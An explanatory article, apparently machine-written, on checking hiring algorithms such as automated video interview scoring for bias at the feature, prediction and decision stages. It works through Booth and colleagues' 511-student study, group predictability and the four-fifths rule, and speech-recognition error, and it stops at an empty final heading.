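# Checking a hiring algorithm for bias at the feature, prediction and decision stages

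## What are the three stages, and what counts as bias at each?

A hiring algorithm is a computer program that assesses job applicants, usually to help an employer shortlist them. Many of these programs use machine learning. Developers train a model on past applicants' material and the scores people gave those applicants, and the model learns to predict such scores for new applicants. The program turns an applicant's material into numbers (the *feature stage*) and uses those numbers to predict a score (the *prediction stage*). The employer then uses the scores, either directly or through a set rule, to decide which applicants advance (the *decision stage*).

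*Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) proposed testing such a system for bias and fairness separately at each stage. Its test case was the automated video interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions and software scores the recordings. The researchers tried the method on mock interviews with 511 college students (the 511-student study). A companion paper, *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning* (Booth, Hickman and colleagues, 2021), compared ways of reducing bias using interviews with 733 participants (the 733-participant study).

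### One applicant, from recording to shortlist

A student in the 511-student study applies for a hypothetical job by answering six questions, which appear one at a time in random order. One asks about a recent difficult work situation and how she approached it. She has a few minutes to prepare, then records an answer of one to three minutes.

Speech recognition software transcribes what she says, and other software counts the words and short phrases in the transcript. Software also measures loudness and small irregularities in her voice from the sound, and movements of her facial muscles and body from the video. Each resulting number is a *feature*, such as how often she says "team" or the median loudness of her voice. The result is a row of about 7,877 numbers describing her, with roughly 7,500 about her words, 250 about her face and body, and 125 about her voice.

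None of these numbers measures hireability, which is what the employer wants to know. Hireability, like conscientiousness, is what psychologists call a *construct*, a quality that an assessment is supposed to measure but that nobody can observe directly. At least three trained raters watched each student's videos and scored her on a scale from 1 to 7. The average of their scores stands in for the construct and is called the *ground truth*. The model learns to reproduce it, and researchers test the model against it. If three raters give a student 5, 5 and 6 for hireability, her ground truth is 5.33. Despite its name, the ground truth can be wrong, because raters can be wrong.

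The model was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, each a series of splits on the features. Booth and colleagues divided the students into five parts, trained the model on four and had it score the fifth, so it never scored a student whose ratings it had been trained on. Say it gives our applicant 4.8. The last step turns each score into a yes or no by ranking everyone by predicted score and keeping the top 10%, about 51 people.

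All three stages lie inside a single scoring system, unlike the steps of recruitment (sourcing, screening, interviewing), where a whole automated video interview counts as one step. The stages are points at which to measure bias, so they also differ from pre-, in- and post-processing, which are classes of remedy. *FairSight* (Ahn and Lin, 2019) matches those classes to the data, the model and the outcome.

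### Bias and fairness

Booth and colleagues take their concepts from psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement. The field's main American rulebook is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education have published together since 1966. Booth and colleagues use the 2014 edition.

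*Measurement bias* is systematic error in a score that affects one group differently from another. If raters gave a hundred men and a hundred women the same 5 for conscientiousness, and the model then scored the women 0.4 lower than the men on average, its scores would show measurement bias. If the model scored everyone 0.4 too low, it would be inaccurate but not biased. This definition adapts wording from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's (SIOP) *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which a committee revised to agree with the Standards.

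Such error has two sources. *Contamination* is irrelevant information in a score, and *deficiency* is relevant information missing from it. *Validity*, the first chapter of the Standards, has examples of both. An employment test with harder vocabulary than the job requires is contaminated, which disadvantages people still learning English. A test of anxiety that covers only bodily reactions is deficient because it leaves out emotional and cognitive ones. A video interview can have both problems. Booth and colleagues argue that if developers train a hireability model only on the voices and gestures of White applicants, it won't capture how applicants of other races show competence, and it will score them on patterns that apply only to White applicants.

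A difference between groups is not in itself bias. Booth and colleagues give the example of height. Men are taller than women on average, so a measure that showed no difference would be faulty. NCME's *Misconceptions about Group Differences in Average Test Scores* (2019) makes the same argument about college admissions tests, and likens blaming them for unequal schooling to blaming a thermometer for global warming. Both sources quote the Standards, according to which a group difference does not prove bias but should make people look harder for it. This closer look matters more for hireability than for height, because anyone can check a height gauge against a tape measure, but hireability can only be checked against the opinions of raters, who may be biased themselves.

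Booth and colleagues use *fairness* to mean a value judgement about how people are treated and what they end up with. People who agree on every number can still disagree about what is fair. One may think each group should get the same share of the jobs, another that jobs should go by merit, and a third that they should go to those who need them most. In general, no allocation satisfies all three. Booth and colleagues also borrow from organisational research the distinction between procedural fairness (how the decision was made), distributive fairness (who got what) and interactional fairness (how the employer explained the decision and treated the applicant). Their measures cover only the first two, so an employer could pass them all and still treat applicants rudely.

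Their article separates bias from fairness more neatly than the Standards do, where lack of measurement bias is one of four views of fairness. The other three are equitable treatment, access to the construct, and valid interpretation and use of scores, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 14* (2026). In machine learning, "bias" and "fairness" often mean the same thing, as Hilliard (2025) notes in a thesis on selection tools.

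They are worth keeping apart because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. In the 733-participant study, Booth and colleagues imagine a model that selects applicants for a warehouse job by physical strength, and so picks more men. Strength is a proxy for sex, but the job also requires it, so the score may be accurate for everyone while some people see the outcome as unfair.

Booth and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a hypothetical college admissions algorithm from Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. By using applicants' race, the algorithm could admit more Black students without lowering average grades. Booth and colleagues call any such algorithm inherently biased, since race is irrelevant to the construct, and treat this as a case where more bias gives a fairer result. They may be wrong that it is more biased. If the other inputs understate Black students' ability,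 a model that uses race can correct for this. Its errors would then differ less between groups, which is less bias by the definition above.

### A chain of noisy messages

Booth and colleagues borrowed a model of communication that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory to find where contamination and deficiency can enter. A sender encodes a message in words or gestures, the message passes through a channel, and a receiver perceives and decodes it. Their example is a woman who tells a friend how she feels about a recent event. A speech impediment may garble some of her words, the friend's hearing loss may remove others, and a poor memory may lose more. If accuracy means that the friend ends up with what she meant, the exchange is systematically less accurate for people with any of these difficulties.

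They then described the whole pipeline as a series of such exchanges. The applicant sends her behaviour to the feature software through a camera and a microphone. The software sends numbers to the model, which sends a score to the people who evaluate or use it. The applicant also sends her behaviour to human raters, whose combined ratings go to the model as ground truth. At each link, an investigator can ask what might be lost or added, and whether either would happen more to one group than another.

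Some links are more likely to introduce bias than others. Copying features from one file to another may corrupt some data, but this is rare on modern hardware and very unlikely to affect women more than men. A video connection is riskier because bandwidth varies with wealth. Software that reads facial expressions is also riskier if it works less well on darker skin.

This view of the pipeline separates the *source* of a bias from its *manifestation*, the measured disparity. Booth and colleagues hold that a model that no longer changes after training cannot be a source, because it always maps the same features to the same score. Any disparity in its output must therefore come from upstream. For this to be true, "upstream" must include the developers' choice of model type, since two kinds of model trained on identical data can produce different disparities.

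Before 2021, Ahn and Lin had already divided ranking systems into data, model and outcome phases and argued for quantifying bias in each. Booth and colleagues added psychometrics, which gives a reason to call some disparities bias and leave others to a judgement about fairness.

### What to measure at each stage

The simplest check at the feature stage is whether the inputs include group membership. Computer scientists call leaving it out "fairness through unawareness", although Booth and colleagues class this as a check for bias. The check is weak because a developer can remove gender but keep vocal pitch, which carries much of the same information.

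*Group predictability* measures how much of that information remains. In the 733-participant study, Booth and colleagues trained a second model to guess each participant's gender from the features. They scored its guesses by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "likely a woman" score than a randomly chosen man. Two women and two men make four such pairs, and if the model orders three of them correctly, the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and perfect prediction is 1.0. The researchers report this figure under fairness but describe it as a type of contamination, which fits their own definitions better. A high value is only a warning, as the warehouse example shows.

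*A Conceptual Framework for Investigating and Mitigating Machine-Learning Measurement Bias* describes two forms that bias can take at the prediction stage. Groups with equal ground truth may get different scores, or the scores may be more accurate for one group than for another. The *accuracy gap* measures the second form as the difference between groups in the correlation of predicted scores with ground truth. Both studies use Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders, because a shortlist depends on who ranks above whom. If the correlation is 0.45 among women and 0.35 among men, the gap is 0.10.

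For the level of the scores there is the *standardised score gap*, or Cohen's d:

d = (men's average − women's average) / s

Here s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within the two groups. Its square is [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of men and women and s₁ and s₂ are their separate standard deviations. If men average 4.5, women average 4.9 and s is 0.8, then d is −0.5. By itself, this is only a group difference, like the one in height. The check for bias compares d for the ground truth with d for the predictions. If d is −0.1 for the raters' scores and −0.5 for the model's, the model has widened the gap.

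At the decision stage, a group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get through. The 733-participant study gives the example of 50 men and 50 women who apply for 10 places, of which 3 go to men and 7 to women. The selection rates are 0.06 and 0.14. The *impact ratio* is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 0.43. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. The calculation doesn't use ground truth, so the ratio measures fairness rather than bias. To look for bias, one can apply the same top-10% rule to the raters' scores and see whether the outcome for each group changes.

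Booth and colleagues sorted sixteen measures in this way. These are the main ones, plus group predictability from the 733-participant study:

| Stage | Measure | Question | Bias or fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature | Fairness through unawareness | Do the inputs omit group membership? | Bias |
| Feature | Group predictability | How well can a model guess the group from the features? | Bias |
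| Prediction | Accuracy gap | Do predictions follow ground truth equally closely in each group? | Bias |
| Prediction | Differential item functioning | Does each rated item relate to the total score in the same way in each group? | Bias |
| Prediction or decision | Change in standardised score gap | Do predictions show the same gap as ground truth? | Bias |
| Prediction or decision | Equalised odds | Do groups have equal true and false positive rates? | Bias |
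| Prediction or decision | Impact ratio | Do groups have equal selection rates? | Fairness |
| Prediction or decision | Counterfactual fairness | Would the same person get the same score as a member of another group? | Fairness |
| Decision | Single threshold | Does one cut-off apply to everyone? | Fairness |

The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the system selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects, where the ground truth determines who is qualified.

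The table has no row for ground truth because Booth and colleagues deliberately left it out. Nobody can observe hireability directly, so researchers must choose a measure of it before they can call any prediction an error. Booth and colleagues leave the testing of that measure to older psychometric techniques, but they do recommend training raters to a common frame of reference, recruiting a diverse panel, monitoring how well its members agree and removing low-quality raters. These precautions are important because the accuracy gap, the change in score gap and equalised odds all treat the ratings as correct.

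## What did the first three-stage analysis of a hiring system find?

Booth and colleagues checked one system's hireability scores for bias in three ways, and the results differed. The scores were about equally accurate for women and men. But the gap between women's and men's average scores was more than three times as wide as in the raters' scores, and a shortlist of the top 10% broke the four-fifths rule. The same checks on six other constructs disagreed in other ways.

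### The students and the raters

Of the 511 students, 62% (about 317) were women and 37% (about 190) were men. Booth and colleagues left the four non-binary students out of the comparison because four people are too few to show how the system treats a group.

The raters acted as an interview committee but scored separately. They rated seven constructs: the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, openness, extraversion, emotional stability and conscientiousness), perceived intelligence and hireability. All seven scores are impressions, so a student's ground truth for conscientiousness is how conscientious she seemed on video, which may differ from how conscientiously she works.

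The raters agreed moderately well. Their averaged scores had a reliability of 0.67, so about two thirds of the variation in them came from differences between students and the rest from disagreement between raters. With three raters per student, this implies a reliability of only about 0.40 for a single rater.

It also limits how well any model can do. Even if a model predicted exactly the average rating that an unlimited panel of similar raters would give, its scores would correlate at only about 0.82 (the square root of 0.67) with the ratings in this study, because those ratings contain noise that no model can predict. The correlations below are best compared with 0.82 rather than 1.

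### The model

IBM's Watson software transcribed the answers, and the researchers kept only phrases whose words occur together much more often than chance would predict. For measurements that vary from moment to moment, such as loudness or smiling, they calculated the median, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and range within each video. They then averaged these summaries over each student's six videos, so the results don't show any change between a student's first and last answers.

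The result was about 15 features for every student. With so many features and so few people, a model can easily pick up patterns that hold only by chance in the students it learned from. To guard against this, Booth and colleagues used *nested cross-validation*, which tests a model on students it did not learn from.

The outer layer is the five-part split of the students, which the researchers balanced so that each part had a similar spread of ground truth. In the inner layer, they chose the number and depth of the random forest's trees, whether to drop common words such as "the", and how rare a word could be before they ignored it. They split the training students into five parts again to compare 36 combinations of these settings, because picking the combination that did best on the test students would have inflated the results. They repeated the whole procedure for each construct.

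They used a random forest but point out that any type of model would have served to demonstrate the checks.

### The feature stage

The system satisfies fairness through unawareness because the researchers deliberately left gender out of its features. This was a design rule rather than a finding. They reasoned that personality, intelligence and hireability by definition don't depend on gender, so including it could only distort the scores.

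Like vocal pitch, shimmer and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients can still reveal gender. Shimmer is a small irregularity in the loudness of the voice, and the coefficients describe how the energy of a sound is spread across frequencies. The researchers kept all of these features because the features probably carry information about the constructs too. But the researchers did not measure group predictability for these students, so the study has no figure for how much gender information the model received.

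Defining gender as irrelevant also doesn't stop a model from using it. The raters scored men higher for emotional stability and women higher for conscientiousness, each by about a third of a standard deviation. A model trained to reproduce those ratings can become more accurate by using any feature that reveals gender.

### The prediction and decision stages

For the decision stage, Booth and colleagues chose a 10% cut-off so that the shortlist would be large enough to calculate selection rates. They applied it to both the predictions and the ground truth, separately for each construct.

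These are the full results. A positive accuracy gap means the predictions were more accurate for women. A negative score gap (Cohen's d, men minus women) means women scored higher on average.

| Construct | Correlation, everyone | Correlation, women | Correlation, men | Accuracy gap | Score gap, ground truth | Score gap, predictions | Impact ratio, ground truth | Impact ratio, predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
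| Agreeableness | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Openness | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.10 | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Emotional stability | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Extraversion | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.54 | −0.12 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
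| Hireability | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.44 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.37 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

How biased the system looks depends on the measure. Booth and colleagues found two accuracy gaps suspicious, for extraversion and conscientiousness. The score gap grew by more than 0.2 for six of the seven constructs, which they count as possible evidence of bias. The impact ratio from the predictions was below 0.8 for all seven.

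Selecting on the raters' scores would also fail the four-fifths rule for four constructs, and for conscientiousness the ratio is only 0.36. At that ratio, a shortlist would have roughly 42 women and 9 men, whereas equal selection rates would give about 32 women and 19 men. Selecting on the model's predictions would give roughly 47 women and 4 men.

The article gives no confidence intervals, which matters most for the accuracy gaps. A rough calculation based on the number of students puts the margin of error on each gap at about ±0.15, so none of the seven is clearly different from zero, including the two that looked suspicious. Booth and colleagues say these gaps are hard to interpret alone and are more useful as a baseline for measuring change after an attempt to reduce bias. The evidence that the score gaps grew is stronger, since by the same kind of calculation the growth exceeds two standard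 errors for every construct except agreeableness.

Women scored higher than men on every construct but emotional stability, in the ground truth and in the predictions. Other systems have leaned the other way. In a 2016 study of in-person mock interviews by Muralidhar and colleagues, automated assessment often rated men substantially higher on qualities such as enthusiasm and competence, according to Booth and colleagues. (Their companion paper describes the same study as finding that predictions were more *accurate* for men, which is a different claim.)

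### The hireability row

Hireability is the construct an employer would care about most, and the model predicted it fairly well compared with the other results in this table. The correlation was 0.43 among women and 0.44 among men. An investigator who ran only this check would see an accuracy gap of −0.01 and report no sign of bias, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a real gap of 0.10.

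Women's average score was 0.11 standard deviations higher than men's in the ground truth and 0.37 higher in the predictions. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would outscore a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time in the ground truth and about 60% in the predictions. Booth and colleagues suspect that the gap grew partly because the predictions ranged only from about 3 to 6, while the raters used 1 to 7.

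These two results are compatible because the accuracy gap compares each student only with others of the same gender. If we subtracted 0.3 from every man's score, the men would stay in the same order among themselves and the correlation among men would still be 0.44. The women's scores wouldn't change, so the accuracy gap would remain −0.01. But many women would now rank above men who used to outscore them, and a shortlist drawn from both groups would include fewer men.

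At the decision stage, selecting candidates by the ground truth gave women and men the same selection rate of 0.10, for an impact ratio of 1.0. Selecting by the predictions gave rates of 0.11 for women and 0.08 for men. The impact ratio fell to 0.70 (0.73 if calculated from the rounded rates), below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

All three answers can be correct, since each check measures something different. Someone could make this system look biased or unbiased by choosing which check to publish.

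The last result is the least certain. The published rates correspond to roughly 32 women and 19 men on the raters' shortlist, and 36 women and 15 men on the model's. Replacing just four men with four women therefore lowers the impact ratio from 1.0 to 0.70. When Booth and colleagues re-ran their model a hundred times in the 733-participant study, the impact ratio varied with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

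The two shortlists would also share few names. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.43, only about 14 of the 51 people on the model's list would be on the raters' list. The impact ratio doesn't measure this overlap, because it depends only on how many people from each group get through.

In 2021 Booth and colleagues wrote that a ratio of 0.70 would support a legal claim of discrimination in the United States. They also wrote that any hiring system used there had to meet the four-fifths rule, even if no one could find bias in it. That advice is now dated, because the Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the federal guidelines containing the rule are unconstitutional.

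### Where the other rows differ

The agreeableness model's predictions correlate at only 0.03 with the ratings, so it is about as good at finding agreeable people as random selection. Random selection would, on average, select men and women at the same rate, but this model had an impact ratio of 0.48, or roughly 40 women and 11 men on the shortlist. Its scores evidently still depended on something that differs between women and men.

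An auditor who looked only for bias could easily miss this. The accuracy gap is −0.07, which is small because the model is useless for both groups, and the score gap grew by only 0.09, the least of any construct. Booth and colleagues say invalidity is a bigger concern here than bias. This seems right, and it suggests checking the overall correlation before any of the gaps. An employer has no good reason to use a model that can't predict the construct, regardless of how its errors are distributed between groups.

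For perceived intelligence, the score gap grew from −0.06 to −0.29 while the impact ratio stayed at 0.64. The impact ratio always divides the lower selection rate by the higher one, so 0.64 could mean that either men or women were disadvantaged, and the disadvantaged group could have switched between the two shortlists. Selection rates for each group would show whether the model left the outcome of selection unchanged, but the article gives them only for hireability.

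In the emotional stability row, the correlation for everyone (0.31) is higher than for women (0.28) or for men (0.21). This can happen when the raters and the model both score one group higher on average, as they did with men here, because pooling the groups adds that shared difference to the correlation. A rough calculation suggests that it accounts for about 0.05 of the 0.31. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would count this as accuracy, though it doesn't help distinguish between people of the same gender.

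### From students to real applicants

Nobody in the study was competing for a real job, and no employer's records show whether the students with high hireability scores would have done well in one. The study compares women with men, but not groups by race, age or disability. It uses a single cut-off, and Booth and colleagues recommend trying others to see how much the impact ratio changes.

Real applicants may behave differently because they have more at stake. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues give this as a reason for training their models on real applicants' interviews in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*. Their models' scores correlated at 0.66 on average with human ratings, and the largest score gap that disadvantaged any group was 0.14. Both figures are much better than those for the students. However, four of the five authors worked for HireVue,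 the company that developed the assessments. The team also used only the words of each answer and trained the models to keep group differences small, so the improvement can't be attributed to using real applicants alone.

The choice of features may matter a good deal. Booth and colleagues fed words, voice and face into a single model, so their table can't show which of these widened the gaps. Three of them, Hickman, Tay and Woo, later tested each kind of feature separately for cognitive ability in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough?* (2025). They found that vocal and visual features added nothing to what the words already predicted. If the same were true of hireability, a developer could drop the pitch and shimmer measurements without losing accuracy.

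But words also carry group differences. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), researchers had language models score interview transcripts directly, without word counts or a random forest. GPT-4o still scored Indian and British applicants differently on hireability after the researchers replaced names and cities with placeholders.

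## What can a check of the features reveal?

Booth and colleagues left gender out of the features in the 511-student study and measured nothing else at that stage. Before the model scores anyone, an investigator can also check for contamination by measuring how well the features predict group membership. She can test whether the software measures the features equally well for every group, which is mainly a check for deficiency. Either problem can occur without the other. Even if the software measured pitch perfectly, pitch would still reveal most applicants' gender. A garbled transcript might lose half of what an applicant said without revealing anything about her background.

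### Why leaving out gender is not enough

Fairness through unawareness works only if none of the remaining features is a *proxy*, one that correlates closely enough with group membership to stand in for it.

Discrimination by proxy is older than machine learning. In redlining, businesses refused services to people from certain neighbourhoods, which let them exclude customers by race without asking anyone's race. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court stopped a company from selecting workers by intelligence test scores and high school diplomas, which both correlated with race. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) describes the core message of that case as being that using proxies is no better than using race itself if the effect is the same. Proxies don't always work against the disadvantaged group, though. Texas admits the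 top 10% of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule doesn't mention race, but it depends on which school a student attended, which correlates with race.

A developer might respond by deleting the obvious proxies too, starting with vocal pitch. This is hard with thousands of features, because many weak proxies add up. Suppose women and men differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 100 features. Given a randomly chosen woman and man, a model using any one of these features could identify which is the woman about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. If the features are independent, the best combination of all 100 would raise this to 76%. Real features overlap, so they add up more slowly, but the students' model had 7,877.

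A recent case suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Stanford University (2026) describes a study of an AI screening tool that, for some jobs, recommended Black or Asian applicants at less than 80% of the rate for the group it recommended most often. NextShark's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* reports that the findings challenged the assumption that removing résumés and demographic information is enough to prevent such disparities. But these disparities don't identify the proxy or even prove that there was one, since the groups may have differed on something the jobs required.

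### Guessing the group from the features

To measure group predictability, an investigator trains a second model to predict each person's group from the features. As with the hiring model, she has to test it on people who were not in its training data.

An outside auditor can run this test even if the vendor keeps the hiring model secret, but she needs to know the gender of the people in the data. The 733-participant study applied the test to each type of feature separately, and researchers can also apply it to the hidden representations inside a language model.

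The 511-student study didn't include the test, but its results imply a minimum for how well the features can predict gender. Men's predicted scores for emotional stability averaged 0.66 standard deviations higher than women's. If the scores follow a bell curve, guessing that the higher scorer in a random pair of one man and one woman is the man would be right about 68% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.68). The model calculated those scores from the features alone, so the features must have contained at least that much information about gender. A model trained to predict gender from the features would probably do better.

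### From a leak to a breach of the four-fifths rule

Feldman and colleagues proved that the success of such guesses limits how unequal a shortlist can be. They used the *balanced error rate* (BER) instead of AUROC because a shortlist and a set of guesses both consist of yes-or-no decisions. The BER is the average of the share of women guessed to be men and the share of men guessed to be women. If the guesser gets 30% of the women and 20% of the men wrong, the BER is 0.25.

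Flipping a coin gives a BER of 0.5. Labeling everyone a woman also gives 0.5, because the label is right for every woman and wrong for every man. Among the 511 students, that label would be correct more than 60% of the time, so ordinary accuracy would make a useless rule look informative.

The proof works by treating a shortlist as a set of guesses. Suppose an employer uses the features, in any way at all, to select a share *a* of the women and a smaller share *b* of the men. Somebody who sees only the result guesses that everyone on the shortlist is a woman and everyone else is a man. He is wrong about the women who missed the shortlist, a share of 1 − a, and about the men who made it, a share of b. His balanced error rate is

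(1 − a + b) / 2

The shortlist depends on nothing but the features, so the best possible guesser with access to those features does at least as well as he does. Let BER stand for that guesser's error rate, the lowest that anyone could achieve. It can't be higher than (1 − a + b) / 2, and rearranging this gives

a − b ≤ 1 − 2 × BER

The gap in selection rates therefore cannot exceed 1 − 2 × BER. If the best guesser has a BER of 0.45, nobody can use the features to select women and men at rates more than 10 percentage points apart, even deliberately. If it has a BER of 0.5, the rates must be equal.

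The four-fifths rule comes in as follows. The impact ratio is b / a, and it falls below 0.8 when a is more than 1.25 × b. The gap a − b is then more than b / 4. Since the gap also can't exceed 1 − 2 × BER, a breach requires b / 4 to be less than 1 − 2 × BER, which means

BER < 1/2 − b/8

A shortlist can fail the four-fifths rule even when it is of little help in guessing who is a woman. In the hireability example, the model selected 8% of the men and 11% of the women, which breaks the rule. With b at 0.08, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.01, or 0.49. Someone who guessed that everyone on the shortlist was a woman and everyone else was a man would be wrong about 89% of the women and 8% of the men, for a balanced error rate of 0.485. That is below the threshold, but hardly better than the 0.5 expected from flipping a coin.

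The threshold gets closer to 0.5 as the employer becomes more selective. It is about 0.44 if the lower group's selection rate is 50%, and 0.499 if the rate is 1%. Feldman and colleagues point out that a company could exploit this by interviewing many people from a group it doesn't intend to hire. That would lower the group's selection rate and make the discrimination harder to detect from the data.

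A BER below the threshold shows that a breach is possible, but not necessarily for a shortlist of a given size. In the proof that a breach is possible, the employer hires everyone the guesser calls a woman. That might be half of the applicants, and the employer may have room for only 10%.

Such an employer's options depend on how the information about gender is spread among applicants. Suppose 3% of women mention something in their answers that no man mentions, and the features otherwise reveal nothing about gender. The lowest possible BER is then 0.485. An employer who shortlists all of these women and 8% of everyone else selects about 10.8% of women and 8% of men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.74.

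If the information is spread more evenly, so that the guesser's scores for women and for men form two overlapping bell curves, a BER of 0.485 is not enough. To shortlist 10% of the women and only 8% of the men, the employer needs a BER of about 0.475, or an AUROC of 0.53. In both cases, a breach is possible even though the features predict sex barely better than chance.

### What a failed guess is worth

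Feldman and colleagues proposed using this result to certify data. An auditor trains the best guesser she can, estimates b and calculates the threshold. If the guesser's BER is above the threshold, she declares that no model using those features can break the four-fifths rule, whatever the model predicts. For the students, one such certificate would have covered hireability and all six other constructs.

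The researchers tested this on promotion exam results for 118 firefighters, 1,000 German credit records and 48,842 US income records. They used each data set in its original form and in 20 versions altered to hide group membership to varying degrees. No model trained on data with a BER above the threshold had an impact ratio far below 0.8. A few were slightly below, which the researchers attributed to error in estimating b.

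But the certificate is only as reliable as the guesser. Suppose men's speaking rates cluster around the average, while half of the women speak much faster and half much slower. A guesser that can draw only one line between slow and fast speakers will do badly, while one that can draw two will do very well. Two of the three kinds of guesser in these experiments were linear and could have missed a pattern like this. The researchers note that a better guesser is a more sensitive detector, so a certificate can become worthless when someone builds a stronger one.

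The sample is also too small to distinguish a BER of 0.49 from one of 0.50. With 317 women and 190 men, the margin of error on a BER close to 0.5 is roughly ±0.045. Narrowing it to ±0.01 would take about 4,800 women and 4,800 men.

A classifier that can guess people's group from the features proves that they contain this information, but one classifier's failure is only weak evidence that they don't. This limitation hardly matters for automated interviews, because voices reveal gender so readily that a system using them would rarely qualify for a certificate. Group predictability is probably more useful for comparing sets of features. If two sets predict hireability equally well and one has a much lower AUROC for gender, a developer has a good reason to prefer that set.

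Even a large leak of group information is only evidence of what a model could do. In the same experiments, some models had impact ratios above 0.8 although the group could be inferred from the data. These models either used the information too little to produce a large disparity or used it in conflicting ways whose effects largely cancelled out.

### Does the software measure everyone equally well?

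Group predictability does not measure whether the features are correct. A microphone records an applicant's words and speech recognition software transcribes them, and either may work less well for some groups. Nearly all the features in the 511-student study came from the transcripts, so transcription errors could affect most of that model's inputs.

Researchers usually measure these errors by the *word error rate*:

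(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in a correct transcript

If an applicant says "I led the team through the merger" and the software transcribes it as "I let the team through merger", it has substituted one word and deleted another. The original has seven words, so the word error rate is 2/7, or about 0.29. The transcript keeps the feature for "team" but loses the one for "led", which might suggest leadership.

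The most direct evidence on hiring comes from Hickman, Langer and colleagues' *Automated speech recognition bias in personnel selection* (2024, in print 2025). They transcribed two samples of mock video interviews, with 1,014 and 414 people, in five ways, one by humans and four by software. They compared the software's accuracy for people who spoke English as a second language and those who didn't, for people of colour and White people (with Black people also as a separate group), and for men and women. They then trained and tested scoring models on the different transcripts to see whether transcription errors affected the scores.

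The commercial speech services were significantly biased in nearly all of these comparisons, some much more than others. But this did not lead to meaningful measurement bias in the interview scores, as measured by either the accuracy gap or the change in the standardised score gap.

This is reassuring and somewhat surprising. It may be because interviews are long, so a model that counts words over several answers can lose many of them and still capture fairly well how the applicant talks. If the software misses one word in ten at random, the raw count of words like "we" or "team" falls, but their share of the applicant's words stays about the same.

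Errors should affect features based on phrases more than those based on single words, because the software has to get every word in the phrase right. If it gets each word right 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another, and its errors are independent, it gets 73% of three-word phrases right for the first group and 51% for the second. The students' model used such phrases.

Another possible explanation is that a model trained on faulty transcripts can learn to account for the errors. If the transcription software regularly writes "let" for "led", the model may learn that "let" goes with high ratings. This only helps people whose speech produces the errors the model has learned.

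A group average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 5% of second-language speakers get such bad transcripts that each loses half a standard deviation on their score. The group's average would fall by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little to notice in samples of this size. An employer who wants to protect these applicants should look for individual transcripts with serious errors rather than rely on the group comparison.

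### A case where the errors did reach the scores

Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025), in *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, found the opposite in software that gives maths tutors feedback on how they talk to students. OpenAI's Whisper transcribes each session, and the language model RoBERTa then labels whether each utterance contains a "talk move", a technique that good tutors use more often, such as asking a student to explain her reasoning.

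The researchers matched utterances by Black and white tutors on length, sound quality, and the speaker's pronouns and approximate age. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors. Whisper also did worse on Black tutors' speech when both groups said identical short phrases, so the cause was probably how the words sounded rather than which words the tutors chose.

These errors changed the results. The table gives the share of utterances that contained a talk move, first according to human experts and then according to the model, with each kind of transcript.

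| Source of the labels | Black tutors | White tutors | Difference (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts | 27.1% | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Model, human transcripts | 25.5% | 22.2% | 3.3 |
| Model, Whisper transcripts | 20.2% | 19.8% | 0.4 |

With human transcripts, the model largely reproduced the experts' finding that Black tutors used more talk moves. With Whisper's transcripts, nearly all of this advantage disappeared. The system was failing to credit Black tutors for better teaching, but an investigator who saw only the last row might think it was treating the groups equally.

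This part of the study included only 13 Black and 13 white tutors, and the difference in the experts' own labels was not quite statistically significant. But there is good evidence that transcription caused the model's loss of accuracy. When Ezema and colleagues retrained Whisper on equal amounts of speech from Black and white tutors, the model's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on Black tutors' utterances and stayed at 0.54 on white tutors' utterances.

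Whisper's errors may have mattered here, but not in the mock interviews, because the tutoring model labeled one utterance at a time, and a single wrong word can decide the label of a short utterance. The model had also been trained on human transcripts, so Whisper's mistakes were new to it. This second difference seems less important, because when the researchers trained the model on both kinds of transcript, its accuracy on Whisper's transcripts hardly changed for Black tutors (0.51 to 0.52) and fell for white tutors (0.54 to 0.51).

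If text length is what matters, a hiring system that scores each short answer separately would be at greater risk than one that pools a whole interview. The result from the mock interviews doesn't show that every system that scores speech is free of this risk.

### Accents, dialects and speech disabilities

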